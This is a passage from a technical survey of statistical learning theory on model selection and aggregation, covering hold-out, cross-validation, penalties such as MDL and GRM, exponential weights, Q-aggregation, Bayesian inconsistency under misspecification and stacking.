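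The first term has the more basic weakness. If a learner's error falls gradually as the sample grows, training on 90 per cent of the data raises the error only slightly. But some learning curves drop suddenly. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits, and the target is a parity function that is 1 when an odd number of the first 950 bits are 1. The learner is given only that the target is the parity of some subset of those 950 bits. Each noise-free example gives one linear equation for the unknown subset, so 1,000 examples almost certainly determine it, and the error is 0. If the learner holds out 100 examples, the remaining 900 equations leave at least 2^50 subsets that fit perfectly. All but one of them are wrong, and a wrong parity function errs on half of all inputs. Holding out fewer examples reduces the risk of having too few training examples to reach such a drop, but makes the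 comparison of candidates less precise.

### Three methods on the segments problem

Kearns and colleagues also compared hold-out, with 10 per cent of the data set aside, against minimum description length (MDL) and Vapnik's guaranteed risk minimisation (GRM). They used the segments problem with 100 segments, 20 per cent label noise and samples of up to 3,000 examples. They dropped the logarithmic factor from Vapnik's penalty because it made GRM uncompetitive. They measured error against the clean target and averaged each result over ten trials.

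| Examples | Lowest error | Segments chosen by MDL | Segments chosen by GRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1,000 | MDL | enough to fit every noisy label | well below 100 |
| About 1,000 to 2,500 | GRM | enough to fit every noisy label | reaches 100 at about 1,500 |
| Above about 2,500 | nearly equal | 100 | 100 |

Hold-out stayed close to whichever of the three methods was best, though it was never the best itself, and it clearly beat each penalty where that penalty did badly. The number of segments it chose rose towards 100 faster than GRM's, overshot slightly, and kept fluctuating, so its error was slightly higher on large samples.

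MDL overfits because of the way it counts bits. Two neighbouring examples from the same target segment have different labels if exactly one of them is flipped, which has probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If they lie on opposite sides of a true switch, the probability is 0.68. A function that fits every label therefore needs about 0.32m + 36 switches, or 676 for 2,000 examples, and describing them takes about 1,850 bits. The true function needs a list of 100 switches and a list of about 400 mistakes, which together take about 2,020 bits. The first entries in a list take the most bits each, so one long list can take fewer bits than two shorter ones. At 4,000 examples, the perfect fit takes about 3,660 bits and the true function 3,560, so MDL jumps to 100 segments. With more noise, this change needs more examples. At a noise rate of 0.4, MDL was still overfitting with 15,000 examples.

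GRM has the opposite fault. With 500 examples, it chose about 40 segments. Going from 40 to 100 would lower the best achievable error on noisy labels by 0.18, from 0.38 to 0.20, but would raise the penalty by about 0.21. With 1,500 examples, the same increase would raise the penalty by only about 0.07.

Rescaling the penalties did not solve the problem. When Kearns and colleagues halved GRM's penalty, it did better on small samples but then overfit for a while as the sample grew, and it recovered more slowly than MDL did. Increasing MDL's penalty made it add too few segments.

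### Why no fixed penalty can succeed everywhere

Kearns and colleagues proved that this difficulty extends beyond the two formulas. They considered every selection method that picks the class with the lowest score, where the score depends only on the training error of the class's fitted rule and the ratio d/m, and rises with both. For each sample size, they found two problems such that every method of this kind, on at least one of them, has an error exceeding the best candidate's by a constant that does not shrink as the sample grows.

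In the first problem, the target is 0 everywhere on [0,1], the classes are the H_d, and three in ten of the 10,000 training labels are flipped. The constant function 0 matches the target but has a training error of 0.30. As d grows, the training error falls steadily and reaches 0 at about 4,200 segments. At that point the fitted function reproduces all the noise and disagrees with the target on about 30 per cent of new inputs.

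The second problem uses noise-free parity functions, and class d contains those that depend only on the first d bits. In 45 per cent of the examples the input is all zeros, on which every parity function is 0. The other inputs are random strings. The target is the parity of the first 4,500 bits. Every function in a smaller class errs on half of the random strings, so its overall error is 0.275. Class 4,500 contains the target, and the sample is large enough to identify it.

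Suppose a penalty rule succeeds on the parity problem. It has then chosen some class H_d*, with d* at least 4,500 and training error 0, over the simplest class, whose training error is about 0.275. In the noise problem, H_d* also has training error 0, so its score is unchanged. The constant function has training error 0.30, so it scores worse than the simplest class did in the parity problem, and the rule again prefers H_d*. The same comparison rules out every class up to a size proportional to m, so whatever class the rule picks has fitted a substantial amount of noise.

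Holding out 10 per cent of the examples works well on both problems. In the parity problem, the 9,000 training examples include about 4,950 random strings, enough to identify the parity function, and the 1,000 held-out examples easily distinguish an error of 0 from one of 0.275. In the noise problem, the function that fits every training label errs on about 42 per cent of the noisy held-out labels, compared with 30 per cent for the constant function.

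Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that the two problems have to be tuned to the sample size, and that the sudden drop in the parity learning curve may not be typical. The performance of hold-out depends on where that drop falls. If the target used 5,200 bits, the full sample would still be enough to identify it, but the 9,000 training examples would not.

The theorem does not cover penalties computed from the data, because they use more than the training error and d/m. Lozano, in *Model selection using Rademacher Penalization*, tested a Rademacher penalty on the same segments problem, with up to 2,000 examples. The penalty gave a lower error than GRM from 50 to 1,300 examples and matched it after that. It did about as well as hold-out below 900 examples and better above. It also approached 100 segments quickly without overfitting later, which rescaled versions of GRM had failed to do.

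Lozano's penalty was half the size that the theory justifies. Arlot and Massart note this practice of leaving out a factor of 2. Lozano's result covers a single problem on which ERM can be computed exactly and quickly, so it shows that a data-based penalty can beat hold-out, but not how often.

### How much to hold out

Kearns studied the choice of γ by treating the error bound as if it were the actual error. For a target with s segments and enough data to learn it, the parts of the bound that depend on γ are, without constants,

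√(s / ((1 − γ)m)) + √(log m / (γm)).

The first term is the cost of training on fewer examples, and the second is the cost of comparing candidates on a finite held-out set. The sum is smallest when

γ/(1 − γ) = (log m / s)^(1/3).

For 10,000 examples, with logarithms to base 2, this means holding out 52 per cent of the data when s = 10, 34 per cent when s = 100 and 23 per cent when s = 500. The share falls because a more complicated target needs more training data, while the error from comparing candidates hardly depends on the target's complexity.

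The formula depends on a number that the learner does not know, but the choice of γ often matters little. When s is small compared with m, the predicted error is almost constant over a wide range of γ. When s is large, γ matters more, so a value suited to complicated targets is a reasonable default for all targets.

Kearns checked this with 5,000 examples and 30 per cent label noise. When the target had 10 segments, holding out anything from 10 to 50 per cent of the data gave nearly the lowest error, but with 100 segments, holding out 50 per cent was clearly worse than holding out 10 per cent. Holding out about 10 per cent was nearly optimal for 10, 100 and 500 segments. That is much less than the formula gives, which supports Kearns's warning that only its qualitative behaviour is meaningful. The predicted fall in the best γ as targets become more complicated was too small to see in the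 experiment.

### Using every example for both purposes

**k-fold cross-validation** uses every example for both training and validation. It divides the sample into k equal folds, trains k times with a different fold left out each time, and averages the k errors on the left-out folds. The learner computes this average for every class, picks the class with the lowest average, and usually trains again in that class on the whole sample. When k equals the sample size m, the method is called leave-one-out cross-validation.

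In k-fold cross-validation, every example is used for both training and testing, but the k tests are not independent, because each fold helps train the rules tested on the other folds. Kearns and colleagues could not extend their theorems to cross-validation for this reason, and much of the later theory is about the effects of this dependence.

Someone about to deploy a fitted rule wants to know that rule's error. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, showed that for ordinary least-squares regression, cross-validation instead estimates the average error of rules fitted to many samples of the same size. In the standard linear model with Gaussian noise, and for given input features, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted rule's true error.

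In linear regression, cross-validating a data set gives no more information about the error of its particular fit than cross-validating a second data set with the same features and new noise. The reason is specific to this model, in which the fitted coefficients are independent of the residuals, the parts of the observed values that the fit leaves unexplained. The true error depends only on the coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, because adding a linear function to all the observations changes every fold's fit by the same function and leaves the errors unchanged.

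This limitation is serious only when the number of features is a sizeable fraction of the number of examples. With few features and many examples, rules fitted to different samples have nearly the same error. Bates and colleagues proved the result only for linear regression, where it also applies to the bootstrap, Mallows's C_p (a relative of AIC), and hold-out estimates when the learner refits on all the data afterwards.

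### Why the usual confidence intervals are too narrow

Many analysts report a cross-validation error with an interval computed as if the m errors were independent. Bates and colleagues tested such intervals on a simulated classification problem. It had 90 examples and 1,000 features, only four of which mattered, and the lowest possible error was 20 per cent. They used ten-fold cross-validation on a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to 0. Intervals meant to miss the true error 10 per cent of the time missed it 31 per cent of the time.

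Cross-validation errors are dependent in two ways. Errors in the same fold come from the same fitted rule, so an unlucky fit raises them all. Errors in different folds are related because the training sets overlap and each fold's examples help to train the other rules. Both kinds of dependence usually make the average error more variable than the formula for independent errors implies. In the simulation, the true variance was about 2.65 times the estimate, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

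Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single run of cross-validation cannot provide an unbiased estimate of its own variance, so the missing covariances cannot be estimated without bias from one run. Bates and colleagues therefore repeat cross-validation within many subsamples to estimate its mean squared error. Their nested cross-validation gave intervals with close to the intended coverage in many simulations where the usual intervals failed, but it needs far more computation.

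### Rating an algorithm instead of a fitted rule

A researcher who proposes a new learning algorithm wants to show that it will do well on other samples too, not just that one fitted rule is good. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, distinguish between evaluating a fitted rule and evaluating the algorithm. Evaluating a fitted rule is easy with held-out data. Evaluating the algorithm can be nearly impossible, even if the analyst can run it as often as they like on real or invented data.

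Suppose N examples are available, and the analyst wants to certify that the algorithm, trained on n examples, has an average error below τ. The test must seldom certify a bad algorithm, with probability at most α, whatever the algorithm and the distribution. Now imagine an algorithm that works perfectly unless its training set contains one of certain rare inputs, in which case it returns a useless rule that is always wrong. If the rare inputs are just common enough to spoil a fraction τ of training sets of size n, the algorithm should fail the test. But with probability (1 − τ)^(N/n), none of the N available examples is a rare input, and an analyst who does not know which inputs are rare cannot expect to hit on one by inventing data. In that case the flawed algorithm looks exactly like a perfect one. A test that certifies the flawed one with probability at most α can therefore certify the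 perfect one with probability at most about

α × (1/(1 − τ))^(N/n).

With α = 0.05 and τ = 0.5, a perfect algorithm has at most about a 10 per cent chance of being certified as better than guessing when the data set is barely larger than the training size. Raising that chance to 80 per cent takes a data set about four times the training size. A more realistic goal is to certify, with 80 per cent probability, that an algorithm with error 0.05 on noise-free labels has error below 0.10. This takes a data set more than 50 times the training size.

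Comparing two algorithms has a similar limit. If their average errors differ by 0.05 and the labels are noise-free, the analyst needs about 57 times as many examples as the training size for an 80 per cent chance of showing which is better. Luo and Barber also prove that a simple test nearly attains the limit for a single algorithm. The test splits the data into separate batches, then trains on n examples and tests on one more in each batch. Reusing the data in cleverer ways can therefore improve little on this test.

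These limits apply to tests that must be valid for every algorithm, including very erratic ones. The natural remedy is to assume **stability**, meaning that removing one training example seldom changes the loss on a new input by much. Luo and Barber show that this assumption helps only when it is extremely strong. If n times the average change goes to 0, then nearly all training sets give rules with the same error, and testing one fitted rule answers both questions. For 0–1 labels, if the analyst can assume only that the average change is at most 2/n, the limit is the same as with no assumption. Whether some other mild assumption would do better is unknown.

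### The number of folds

Analysts commonly use five or ten folds, mostly by convention. *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2025) splits the mean squared error of the cross-validation estimate into two main parts. The first measures how much the learned rule's error changes when a fold is left out of training, and the second is the covariance between folds. More folds reduce the first part but can increase the second, so no single number of folds is best for all problems.

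Using many folds helps in the parity problem with 950 bits and 1,000 examples. Ten-fold cross-validation trains on 900 examples at a time and estimates the error at about 1/2, although the rule trained on all 1,000 makes no mistakes. Leave-one-out correctly estimates 0. Nachum and colleagues make the same point with a learner of linear functions.

The argument for using few folds comes from a simple learner. *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2026) analyses ERM over the two constant functions, the class H_1 in the segments problem, when every label is a fair coin toss. The learner returns the more common label, and its true error is always 1/2. The paper's formulas give the following typical (root mean squared) errors for an estimate from 1,000 examples.

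| Method | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Separate test set of 1,000 further examples | 0.016 |
| 2 folds | 0.020 |
| 10 folds | 0.024 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.081 |

Leave-one-out does badly because of ties. If the sample contains exactly 500 labels of each kind, removing any example leaves a majority of the opposite label, so the learner predicts that label and is wrong. The estimated error is then 1 instead of 1/2. Ties occur in only about 2.5 per cent of samples, but they account for nearly all of the 0.081.

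For this learner, the mean squared error grows in proportion to √k/m, and two folds are best for large samples. Even then, the error is 1 + 2/π, or about 1.64, times that of a separate test set of size m. The result extends to ERM over any class with at least two hypotheses, because two of them disagree on some input, and ERM becomes a majority vote when the distribution always produces that input with a random label. ERM therefore cannot guarantee a mean squared error better than order √k/m. For some other learning rules, the worst case is of order k/m, which is no better than testing on a single fold.

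These findings contradict some of the earlier theory. Bounds based on stability predict that the majority learner's estimate gets worse with fewer folds, because removing a large fold changes the majority more often, but the estimate improves. Nachum and colleagues also found mistakes in two published proofs. One supported a 1997 theorem of Kearns and Ron that accurate leave-one-out estimates require the learner's error to be stable. Yet cross-validation perfectly estimates the error of at least one learner that is far from stable.

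Ten-fold cross-validation is still a sensible default. On the majority problem, its error is only about a fifth higher than with two folds, and training on 90 per cent of the data is much safer than training on half if the learning curve is steep.

### Candidates that are nearly tied

Choosing the best candidate differs from estimating its error. When two candidates are tested on the same held-out examples, only the inputs on which they disagree affect the comparison. Lei therefore recommends a confidence interval for the difference in error between two models instead of a separate interval for each. According to *Model Class Selection* (2025), the cross-validation estimate of such a difference is approximately normal in large samples if the fitting procedures satisfy a weak form of stability, and a single split can give unstable results.

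Ordinary cross-validation can still fail to find the true model when there is one. In linear regression, the probability that it prefers a model with a superfluous variable to the true model may not go to 0 as the sample grows. More data makes the comparison more precise, but brings the two fitted models closer together at the same rate. One remedy, according to Lei, is to train on a fraction of the data that shrinks as the sample grows and test on the rest, the reverse of the usual split. Another is to report a **model confidence set**, which contains every model whose error is statistically indistinguishable from the lowest. Choosing the simplest model in that set can recover the true one in classical problems where ordinary k-fold cross-validation fails.

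Choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal candidates does little harm to prediction. If the best of 20 candidates has an error 0.01 lower than the second best, identifying it with confidence requires about 134,000 held-out examples under the hold-out bound, but choosing the second best raises the error by only 0.01. In *Distribution-Free Deviation Bounds and the Role of Domain Knowledge in Learning*, Marcondes and Peixoto (2023) select a class by cross-validation and then learn within it from a separate sample. Their bounds depend on the VC dimension and on a similar gap, between the lowest error in the best class and the lowest error in the next best.

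Marcondes and Peixoto argue that researchers have given too little attention to which classes should be candidates. In their simulations of high-dimensional linear regression, selecting among classes designed around prior knowledge could reduce the error by orders of magnitude compared with least squares and standard penalised regression, provided that the target matched that knowledge and there was an efficient way to search the collection of classes.

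## Combining classes instead of choosing one

The hold-out method and cross-validation both fit a rule in each class and then keep only one. When the rules predict numbers and the loss is the squared difference between prediction and label, a combination of the rules can predict better than the best single rule.

### Two bad candidates with a good average

Suppose each label is +1 or −1 and the labels have mean 0.1, so 55 per cent of them are +1. One candidate always predicts +1 and the other always predicts −1. Risk is expected squared loss. The first candidate is off by 2 on 45 per cent of examples, so its risk is 0.45 × 4 = 1.8. The second is off by 2 on the other 55 per cent, so its risk is 2.2. The average of the two always predicts 0, which is off by 1 on every example, so its risk is 1.

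With 100 training examples and ties broken by a coin toss, the worse candidate has the lower training loss about 16 per cent of the time. Choosing the candidate with the lower training loss therefore gives an average risk of about 1.86. Always choosing the better candidate would reduce that only to 1.8.

For squared loss, the risk of an average equals the average of the candidates' risks minus their average squared distance from the averaged prediction. If labels are +1 and −1 equally often, and one candidate always predicts +1 while the other always predicts −1, the average has risk 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. If the predictions of two candidates typically differ by D, averaging them gives a risk D²/4 below the average of their risks. This reduction can be too small to make up for a bad candidate. If 90 per cent of the labels were +1, the candidate that predicts +1 would have risk 0.4, while the average,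 which predicts 0, would still have risk 1.0. The learner therefore has to use the data to decide when to average.

They can do so because averaging helps most when the candidates are hard to tell apart. The difference between two candidates' losses on one example fluctuates in proportion to D, so m examples cannot reliably reveal a gap in risk smaller than about D/√m. A learner that must pick one candidate can lose that much, which is of order 1/√m if D is large. Suppose it averages the two instead. The excess risk over the better one is then at most

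D/(2√m) − D²/4,

which is never more than 1/(4m). If the candidates are far apart, their average beats both, and if they are close together, a wrong choice costs little.

As in the hold-out method, the candidates are K fixed rules that the learner trained on other data. The excess risk depends on ln K because the best-looking of many candidates is more likely to owe its place to luck. Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov proved in *Learning by mirror averaging* (2008) that any selector, a method that must return one of the candidates, can have an excess risk of order √(ln K/m). Suitable combinations of the candidates achieve order ln K/m, which Tsybakov had shown in 2003 to be the best possible rate.

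*PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (Audibert, 2010) gives versions with explicit constants for labels and predictions between −1 and 1. With 5,000 examples, there are sets of 20 candidates for which every selector has an expected excess risk of at least 0.014 on some distribution. For the same numbers of candidates and examples, one of the combinations below guarantees an expected excess risk of at most 0.005 on every distribution.

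### Convexity and its price

A set of functions is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. The set of all constants between −1 and 1 is convex, but the set containing only the two constant candidates is not. Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (1998), in *The importance of convexity in learning with squared loss*, related convexity to the number of examples a learner needs. If a class is convex and has finite pseudo-dimension (a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions), about 1/ε examples are enough for excess risk ε, up to a logarithmic factor. If the class is not convex and the learner must return a member of it, they stated a lower bound of order 1/ε² on the number of examples.

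The problem arises when the target is equally far from two members of the class, as it is in the example when the labels have mean 0. A tiny shift in the mean then determines which member is better, and the learner needs about 1/ε² examples to detect it. In a convex class the best member is unique, because the average of two different, equally good members would be better than both.

*Agnostic Learning Nonconvex Function Classes* (Mendelson and Williamson, 2002) identified a gap in the proof of the lower bound. It also showed that fast rates hold for most targets even when the class is not convex, depending on how far the target is from those with two best approximations. For instance, with a label mean of 0.5, a selector picks the wrong constant in fewer than one in a million samples of 100 examples. *Correction to "The Importance of Convexity in Learning With Squared Loss"* (Lee, Bartlett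 and Williamson, 2008) acknowledges the error and shows that the bound still holds for finite-dimensional classes and many others, including all the examples in the original paper.

Minimising training loss over the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the candidates, is an obvious remedy, but it can fail because the hull may be much richer than the candidates. *Deviation optimal learning using greedy Q-aggregation* (Dai, Rigollet and Zhang, 2012) gives an example. In a version with m = 10,000 inputs, each input is observed once with noise of standard deviation 1, and the true function is 0 everywhere. One of the K = 113 candidates is the true function. Each of the others is 0 except at a single input, where it is +100 or −100, with one candidate of each sign at each of 56 inputs. By giving these candidates small weights, a member of the hull can match the noise at all 56 inputs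 exactly. Its mean squared error against the true function is then about 56/10,000 = 0.0056, twelve times (ln K)/m. Picking the candidate with the lowest training loss would almost certainly have found the true function.

The hull also contains better functions, so aiming for the best of them may be worth a slower rate. Audibert lists Tsybakov's optimal rates for three targets, and the table gives their values for 5,000 examples, with constants omitted.

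| Target | Rate | 20 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single candidate | ln K/m | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |
| Best weighted average | the smaller of K/m and √(ln(1 + K/√m)/m) | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| Best linear combination | K/m | 0.004 | 0.2 |

With the two constants, the best single candidate has risk 1.8 and the best weighted average has risk 0.99, so the slower rate matters little compared with the reduction in risk. With 1,000 candidates, one of them nearly right, the slower rate may outweigh what averaging gains.

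### Exponential weights

Catoni and Yang independently found the first method that reaches the ln K/m rate, the progressive mixture rule:

1. Give all candidates equal weight.
2. After each example, recompute the weights, making each one proportional to e^(−λL), where L is the candidate's total squared loss so far.
3. Average the weights from all these stages, including the starting weights, and use the result to average the candidates' predictions.

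If labels and predictions lie between −1 and 1, λ = 1/8 gives an expected excess risk of at most 8 ln K/(m + 1). Juditsky and colleagues derived the same procedure from an optimisation method, extended it to other losses, and called it mirror averaging.

The bound holds on average over samples, and the excess risk can be much larger on unlucky ones. Audibert proved this in *No fast exponential deviation inequalities for the progressive mixture rule*, using two opposite constants like those above. Each additional −1 label raises the loss of the candidate that predicts +1 by 4 relative to the other. With λ = 1/8, a lead of ten labels gives the other candidate more than 99 per cent of the weight. If the less likely label stays ahead for most of the sample, the rule behaves like a selector that has picked the wrong candidate. When the two labels are nearly equally likely, this happens often enough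 that the excess risk is of order √(ln m/m) with a probability that shrinks only as a power of m. Dai and colleagues found a similar problem when the inputs are fixed and the weights come from the whole sample. At the usual setting, the excess risk can be at least σ²/(4√m), where σ² is the noise variance, with probability at least 0.07.

### The star algorithm and Q-aggregation

Audibert's star algorithm has a guarantee that holds with high probability. It takes two steps:

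1. Find the candidate with the lowest training loss.
2. Draw a line segment from that candidate to each of the others, so that each point on a segment is a weighted average of two candidates. Return the point with the lowest training loss on any segment.

The segments form a star with the first candidate at its centre. With the two constants there is only one segment, which contains every constant between −1 and 1. The algorithm returns the sample mean of the labels, whichever candidate it found in the first step. On 100 examples its average risk is about 1.0, compared with 1.86 for the selector.

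The star algorithm keeps the search small by considering only segments that start at one good candidate. Audibert notes that minimising training loss over the segments between all pairs can give a rate no better than m^(−2/3), even with three candidates. For labels and predictions between −1 and 1, the star algorithm's excess risk is at most 200 ln(3K(K − 1)/δ)/m with probability at least 1 − δ. At K = 20, m = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.40, while Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.21 for selecting a single candidate. For the same K and δ, the star bound is smaller only above about 19,000 examples. Audibert attributes the large constant to the intricate proof, not to the algorithm. The algorithm does not need to know the range of the labels.

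Q-aggregation keeps the whole convex hull but discourages averages of candidates that are individually poor. For weights θ_1, …, θ_K that sum to 1, it minimises

(1 − ν) × (training loss of the weighted average) + ν × (weighted average of the training losses).

With ν = 0 this minimises over the hull, and with ν = 1 it picks the single candidate with the lowest training loss. In the example with ν = 1/2, the minimum is at twice the sample mean, or at the nearer of +1 and −1 if that lies outside the interval. If the sample mean is 0.1, the prediction is 0.2, with a risk of 1.0. If it is 0.5 or more, the evidence for +1 is strong enough that the method stops averaging and returns that constant.

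*Optimal learning with Q-aggregation* (Lecué and Rigollet, 2013) proves that Q-aggregation reaches the ln K/m rate both on average and with high probability. The proof covers any loss that is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, and does not change too abruptly. An analyst can also give some candidates more prior weight than others, in which case ln(1/prior weight) replaces ln K in the bound.

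Dai and colleagues showed that a greedy version, which adds at most one candidate per step, reaches the optimal rate after two steps. They tested it on 50 examples with 200 random candidates and noise of standard deviation 2, averaging the results over 500 repetitions. The true function was the first candidate plus a random disturbance, so no candidate was exactly right.

| Method | Excess mean squared error over the best candidate |
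|---|---|
| Single candidate with the lowest training loss | 0.51 |
| Star algorithm | 0.43 |
| Lowest training loss over the convex hull | 0.41 |
| Exponential weights, tuned by cross-validation | 0.39 |
| Greedy Q-aggregation, 2 steps | 0.42 |
| Greedy Q-aggregation, 5 steps | 0.36 |
| Greedy Q-aggregation, 40 steps | 0.33 |

Selection also varied the most, with a standard deviation of 0.76, compared with 0.37 for 40 greedy steps. The simulation favours Q-aggregation because the noise was high enough that no weighted average was expected to beat the best candidate. In a problem like the one with two constants, minimising over the hull would do better.

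### Classification error offers no such discount

If the learner must name a label and each mistake has a loss of 1, the two constant candidates have errors of 0.45 and 0.55, and a rule that chooses between them at random has an error between those values. The reduction of D²/4 came from the curvature of squared loss, but the expected number of mistakes is linear in the probability of answering +1, so random choice gives no such reduction. Lecué and Rigollet point out that when the loss is linear, no method can guarantee an excess below order √(ln K/m).

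Letting the learner return a rule from outside the class does not improve the worst-case rate either, because the lower bound of order √(d/m) for a class of VC dimension d still applies.

Combining real-valued scores under a convex surrogate restores the fast rate for the surrogate loss. Juditsky and colleagues proved that, under the exponential loss used in boosting, mirror averaging over K candidates with m examples has an expected excess loss of at most e ln K/m, which is 0.0016 for 20 candidates and 5,000 examples. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, relate excess surrogate loss to the excess error rate. For example, when an input's ±1 labels have mean v, a score with the wrong sign adds |v| to the probability of a mistake and at least v² to the expected squared loss. Averaged over inputs, the excess error is therefore at most the square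 root of the excess squared loss.

Taking the square root turns ln K/m back into √(ln K/m). Both excesses are also measured relative to the best function of any kind. If the best candidate's squared loss is 0.04 above the lowest possible, the bound allows an error rate 0.2 above the lowest possible, however much data there is.

### Bayesian averaging usually ends in a selection

Bayesian model averaging is the standard statistical method for combining models. It gives each model a prior probability, multiplies this by the probability the model assigns to the observed data, and uses the resulting posterior probabilities as weights. For fixed candidates, this is exponential weighting with λ = 1 and the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual label.

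Suppose again that 55 per cent of labels are +1, and that model A gives +1 a probability of 0.8 while model B gives it 0.2. If the models have equal priors and 100 examples contain 55 labels of +1 and 45 of −1, the odds in favour of A are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. The Bayesian average then predicts +1 with a probability of nearly 0.8. Its expected log loss is 0.847, while weighting the models equally would give 0.693.

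Bayesian averaging favours Model A because it is closer to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a model's expected log loss minus the lowest possible expected log loss. Posterior probability normally concentrates on the closest model, even if that model is poor, and the closest model may not make the fewest mistakes. Suppose one model is right on 90 per cent of inputs and always gives its answer probability 0.999, while another is right on 80 per cent and always gives its answer probability 0.8. Their expected log losses are 0.69 and 0.50, so Bayesian averaging ends up with the second model, even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

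For some tasks, the closest model is also the best one to use. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) note in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that this is true of standard linear regression when the aim is a low squared error. In such cases, one might expect Bayesian inference to work well even if every model is wrong, provided the posterior reaches the closest model. Two sets of examples show that the posterior may not reach it.

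### A posterior that never finds the best classifier

Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, constructed a problem in which the error of Bayesian classification stays well above the lowest available error, however much data it sees. Each of infinitely many classifiers predicts the value of its own yes/no feature. One good classifier has error opt, and all the others have a higher error b. A fraction 2b of the examples are hard, and on these each bad classifier is right with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The remaining examples are easy, and every bad classifier is right on them.

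With opt = 0.2, b = 0.35 and 1,000 examples, about 700 examples are hard, so a bad classifier fits the whole sample with probability about 2⁻⁷⁰⁰. At least one of the first 2⁷⁰⁰ bad classifiers probably fits it. If the prior falls off roughly as 1/k for the kth classifier, naming that one takes about 700 bits. The good classifier makes about 200 mistakes, and describing them takes 1,000 × H(0.2), or about 722 bits, where H is the binary entropy from the formula for minimum description length (MDL). The bad classifier therefore has the shorter description and the higher posterior probability. Both description lengths grow in proportion to the sample size, so more data strengthens the preference for a bad classifier.

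The argument works whenever 2b is less than H(opt). The gap is largest at opt = 0.2, where Bayes and MDL can end up with an error of about 0.36, which is about 0.16 above opt. MDL also overfitted on the segments problem, but it recovered once the sample was large enough. It doesn't recover here because there are infinitely many bad classifiers.

The failure requires a class of infinite VC dimension and a prior that declines slowly. If the prior falls as 1/k², the construction gives a gap of at most about 0.02. Grünwald and Langford also proved that Bayesian prediction's long-run fraction of mistakes cannot exceed H(opt), which is about 0.08 when opt is 0.01. Minimising training error plus √(description length/m), which has the guarantee given earlier for MDL-style codes, does find the good classifier. In the example, the bad classifier's penalty is about 0.49, which outweighs its advantage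 of 0.2 in training error.

The problem comes from the way the classifiers become probability models. The usual conversion assumes that the best classifier errs at the same rate on every input. Here the noise depends on the input, so none of the models is true. Grünwald and Langford reply to several objections that a Bayesian might raise:

- **Bayesian inference does not promise anything when every model is wrong.** They answer that people use it for classification in that situation all the time, because they rarely know how the noise arises.
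- **Diaconis and Freedman had already shown that Bayesian inference can be inconsistent.** Those results require the truth to have prior probability 0. In the new example, the good classifier can have a prior probability as close to 1 as one likes.
- **Theorems guarantee convergence to the closest model.** These assume a simple set of models, or one that contains all mixtures of its members. Adding the mixtures would restore convergence, but the closest mixture may classify worse than the best original classifier.
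- **Bayesians seldom convert 0–1 classifiers in this way.** They concede this as a weak point, since the conversion is standard mainly for classifiers with real-valued outputs.

### Easy points that break a regression

Grünwald and van Ommen found the same kind of failure in ordinary regression in a 2017 journal paper. For each example, they toss a fair coin. On heads, the input is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and the output is noise around 0. On tails, the input and output are exactly 0. The models are polynomials of degree 0 to 50 with the same amount of noise at every input. The best polynomial is the constant 0, which belongs to the simplest model and has substantial prior probability.

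With 100 examples, about 50 of them at the point (0, 0), the Bayesian average fits the noise and predicts badly. As the sample grows, the posterior moves to polynomials of ever higher degree. The points at (0, 0) cause the problem even though they lie exactly on the correct curve, and standard Bayesian inference does very well when they are removed.

The reason is that a mixture of models can have a lower log loss than any single model. The data here have no noise at 0 and a lot elsewhere. A single model has the same noise level everywhere, but a mixture of complicated curves with little noise can give a narrow predictive distribution at 0, where the curves agree, and a wide one elsewhere, where they differ. The posterior therefore favours these curves, although each predicts poorly on its own. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. It is not a problem for an analyst who cares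 only about log loss.

Their fix is to raise the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior. With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian inference, and with η = 0 the data have no influence. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data by predicting each example from those before it. In the experiment with 100 examples it picked about 0.4, so the sample counted as about 40 examples, and the predictions became very good. Treating η as another unknown with its own prior does not work, because the resulting values do not penalize the complicated models enough.

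SafeBayes did hardly worse than standard Bayesian inference when the model was correct. When the model was wrong, it did much better and also beat AIC and cross-validation. One of its four versions was uncompetitive, and none of the other three was clearly the best. Grünwald and van Ommen show the inconsistency by simulation, not proof, and say that whether it occurs in real data needs further study. The method also requires the analyst to specify which loss matters, while a posterior is normally supposed to serve every purpose.

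### Stacking

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, argue that Bayesian model averaging is flawed when the process that generated the data is not among the candidates. They propose to choose weights for the quality of the combined prediction, and not for how probable it is that each model is true:

1. For each example, compute the probability that each model gives to it after fitting on all the other examples.
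2. Find the weights, non-negative and summing to 1, for which the weighted averages of these probabilities have the lowest total log loss.
3. Fit each model to the full sample and combine the predictions with those weights.

With models A and B above, and 55 of 100 labels equal to +1, stacking gives A a weight of 0.58 and B a weight of 0.42. The combination predicts +1 with probability 0.55 and has an expected log loss of 0.688, the lowest possible. Neither weight tends to 1 as the sample grows, because neither model is adequate alone.

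The search in step 2 is a convex problem. Any proper scoring rule, meaning a loss minimised on average by predicting the true probabilities, can replace the log loss. Step 1 would normally require a separate fit for every example, but Yao and colleagues avoid this by reweighting the results of a single fit to approximate each leave-one-out fit. Based on simulations and real data, they recommend stacking. When computing time is short, they suggest a faster method that uses AIC-type weights stabilised by resampling.

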